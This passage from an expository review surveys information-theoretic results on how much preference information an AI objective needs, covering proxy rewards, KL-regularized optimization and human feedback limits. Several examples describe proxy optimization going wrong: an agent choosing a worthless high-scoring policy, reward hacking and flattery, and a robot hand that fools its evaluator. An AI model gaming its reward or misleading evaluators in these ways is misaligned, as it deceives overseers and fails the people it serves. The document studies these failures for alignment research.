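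Two more numbers enter the theorem. The first, $q$, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true value under the same uninformed proxy. The second, $p$, is about attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which an agent who knows the environment could bring it about, and average this over the possible environments. Then $p$ is the largest such average for any outcome. If performance reaches the safety threshold, true values are independent and identically distributed across outcomes, and the set of results the agent can attain is unrelated to their true values, then

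$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(q)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$.

A simple case explains the formula. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, and suppose that only one group will turn out to be attainable. Each outcome is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0), and one in a hundred is good. The designer has to fix her proxy before she knows which group is attainable. She wants the agent to end up with a good outcome half the time, so for an average group the proxy's favourite outcome must be good half the time. Raising that chance from 1% to 50% in one group takes

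$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} = 2.33 \text{ bits}.$$

The designer's feedback about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the bits required for each group add up to about 2.3 million. By Jensen's inequality, making some groups safer than others would require more bits on average. The general theorem gives the same figure for an attainability of one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and a $q$ of 0.01.

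Almost all of this information goes into a contingency plan. If the designer knew which group was attainable, she would need 2.33 bits.

### Whether the requirement is out of reach

The required 2.3 million bits are about 290 kilobytes. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, collecting that much information takes at least 12.3 million comparisons. In their experiments on video games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of two-second clips took about five hours of human work. At that rate, 12.3 million would take around six years of full-time work, which a large company could pay for. With an attainability of one in a billion, the same calculation gives 6,000 years of work, and comparing long records of an agent's work would take much longer than comparing short clips.

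Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent. Describing one outcome, a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of safe outcomes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough, however long the full description is. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare. They could be that rare among all possible computer records, since nearly all such records are gibberish. But most of the information would then serve to distinguish gibberish from ordinary records, which a pretrained model can already do.

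The theorem's least realistic assumption is that true values are independent across outcomes, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. In a second theorem, Marklund and colleagues let the designer divide outcomes into clusters, with the same true value throughout each cluster and independent values between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the cluster.

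They argue that this often changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case where either every outcome in a cluster is attainable or none is, $p$ does not change. At the opposite extreme, suppose a cluster contains a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real environments probably lie somewhere in between, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the amount of information required is prohibitive.

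### Pretraining and written principles

The theorem counts information about preferences from any source, and a language model's training text contains a lot of it. If each word in a trillion words of text gave a thousandth of a bit about what people value, without repetition, the total would be a billion bits, over 400 times the 2.3 million in the example. A reward model with a billion 16-bit parameters could hold 16 billion bits, but not the contingency plan in the coding example, which would take about $8 \times 10^{18}$ bits at a terabyte for each of a million outcomes.

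Written principles are much shorter. English text carries roughly one bit per character, so a 20,000-word document holds about 100,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues include such principles among the objectives their results cover. But a short rule such as "do not cause a blackout" can sort a very large number of outcomes if the model already understands what a blackout is. Like the password, the rule gives access to information that the model already has. When the model uses the rule to score outcomes, the scores can contain far more information about preferences than the rule itself.

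This argument weakens the case that the requirement is impossible to meet, but it doesn't show that such an objective would be safe. The theorem gives only a necessary amount of information, and a proxy can contain billions of correct bits and still give its highest score to a bad outcome. A model may also make a systematic error by connecting the words of a rule to the wrong concept, such as what people approve of when they see it instead of what they would want if they knew everything relevant.

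The theorem assumes that, given the true values, the proxy does not depend on the environment. It therefore does not apply when the agent's objective is to find out what people want and act on the answer, because the proxy then changes as the agent learns. Marklund and colleagues mention this possibility but do not analyse it.

### Optimizing a poor proxy gently

A proxy with too little information for a highly capable agent can still be useful to a restricted one. Marklund and colleagues prove this result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for an agent that maximizes $\lambda$ times its expected proxy score minus the KL divergence from a reference distribution. The reference is a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ sets the selection pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive $\lambda$ raise the expected true value above the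 contemporary value, as long as the policies in the reference distribution sometimes differ in true value.

With this penalty, the agent's best strategy is softmax selection from the reference distribution at a temperature of $1/\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the expected true value changes with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value under the reference distribution. Any proxy that is positively correlated with true value under that distribution therefore helps at first.

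For example, suppose half of the reference policies are worth 0.6 and get a proxy score of 1, and the other half are worth 0.5 and get a score of 0. One other policy, with a probability of one in a million, is worthless but gets a score of 2. A random choice is worth 0.55 on average. At $\lambda = 3$ the average rises to 0.595, and the KL divergence is half a nat. At $\lambda = 20$ the agent chooses the worthless policy 99.9% of the time, and the divergence is 13.8 nats.

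The theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and $\lambda$ exist. The improvement may be tiny, and a designer with a particular proxy cannot use the theorem to find where its decline begins. In the example, the worthless policy overtakes the good ones at about $\lambda = 13$.

### Feedback from people with limited attention

Two papers study how much information about preferences people can supply in the first place. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a channel with two stages. A person's true aim first becomes an internal judgment and then an observable label, and each stage can lose information. Let $C$ be the most information that the feedback can carry about the aim. If there are $M$ equally likely aims, and acting on the wrong one costs 1, the expected loss is at least

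$$1 - \frac{C + \log 2}{\log M}.$$

With 1,000 possible aims and feedback that carries one bit, the loss is at least 0.80. To get the loss down to 0.1, the feedback would have to carry about 8 bits.

Cao stresses that this lower limit does not depend on the number of labels. This holds in the model only because each new label concerns a new aim. If many labels concern the same aim, their information adds up. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the lower limit for 1,000 possible aims falls to zero after 48 labels. The result therefore applies to a request that a user makes once and nobody clarifies, but not to a stable preference that thousands of comparisons can reveal.

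Cao also gives an upper limit on the loss, using the identity between KL divergence and mutual information that underlies the accounting rule for reference distributions. If the policy absorbs one bit per label, this limit is at least 59 points above the training loss, as in the calculation with $N$ comparisons. In that case the two limits are far apart, and collecting more labels does not bring them closer.

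Cao splits the information a model absorbs from its labels into a part about people's true aims and a remainder. Once the first part reaches its maximum, further training can only add to the remainder, and Cao links this to flattery and reward hacking. The link is doubtful for a bias that all annotators share, because the remainder measures noise and a shared bias is a systematic error. If every annotator always prefers flattery, the labels are predictable once the true aims are known, so learning to flatter adds nothing to the remainder.

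*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) allows the information per label to vary. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the difference between the two scores with $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the real difference in value and $\beta$ measures how much attention the annotator gives to that difference. The full model also includes a term for habits such as favouring the first answer. An even split of labels can mean the answers are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason people rarely notice. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in value.

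When attention is low, the information per label is proportional to $\beta^2$. Suppose $\Delta$ is 2. At $\beta = 1$, annotators choose correctly 88% of the time, and each label carries 0.47 bits about which answer is better. At $\beta = 0.1$, these fall to 55% and 0.007 bits. By Xing's bound, identifying the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 2 labels in the first case, 82 in the second, and about 8,100 at $\beta = 0.01$. At 0.007 bits per label, collecting the 2.3 million bits from Marklund and colleagues' theorem would take over 300 million comparisons.

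Unlike Cao's lower limit, this one falls as labels accumulate, provided annotators pay some attention to the difference. But when attention varies between comparisons, even unlimited data can produce the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C by a slight margin, but B to C by a much larger one because that difference is easy to see. Although every majority is correct, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A, because B's clear win over C raises its score.

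Xing's measurements support parts of the model. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how large the difference was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people decided faster when it was large. Recording response times might therefore help developers distinguish equal answers from answers whose difference is hard to see. But the task had a visible right answer, and judging text quality may be different.

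Xing also tested whether any single set of scores could explain 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models. The votes fitted a single set worse than chance alone would explain ($p = 0.008$), but the misfit was only about 0.001 bits per vote after a correction for sampling noise, and it was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side. It could also arise because different people voted on different prompts. The data do not show that uneven attention seriously distorts the leaderboard.

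### Asking again as the agent learns

The contingency plan in Marklund and colleagues' theorem is so long because the designer has to fix the proxy before the agent knows which outcomes are attainable. If the agent could first find that out and then ask about those outcomes, the 2.3 million bits in the simple case would shrink to 2.33 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore propose updating the proxy throughout the agent's work, though they have no theorem for this case.

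Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. They prove that with $M$ possible actions, an action never needs to contain more than $\log M$ of information about the environment to achieve a given expected reward. A choice among a million policies therefore needs at most 20 bits, even if an objective fixed in advance would take millions of bits to specify. The limit is less reassuring for neural networks, because it is 16 billion bits for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters. It also applies to the information the final choice must contain, not to the number of questions someone has to answer to find it.

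Christiano and colleagues directly tested whether it helps to keep collecting feedback during training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal, and the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned from early play and was a poor guide to the situations that a better player reached.

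New questions also have to cover the cases where feedback is misleading. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers a problem where these cases are rare and two versions of people's preferences differ only there. With a limited number of questions, no learner can reliably tell the two versions apart, so it must lose some value in at least one of them. The obstacle disappears if the learner can recognize those cases and direct its questions to them, which in practice requires someone to know where the feedback is misleading.

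Continued feedback also can't undo an irreversible outcome, and it doesn't help when a bad outcome looks good to the evaluator. The person watching the robot hand could have answered thousands more questions from the same camera angle without discovering that the hand wasn't holding the object.
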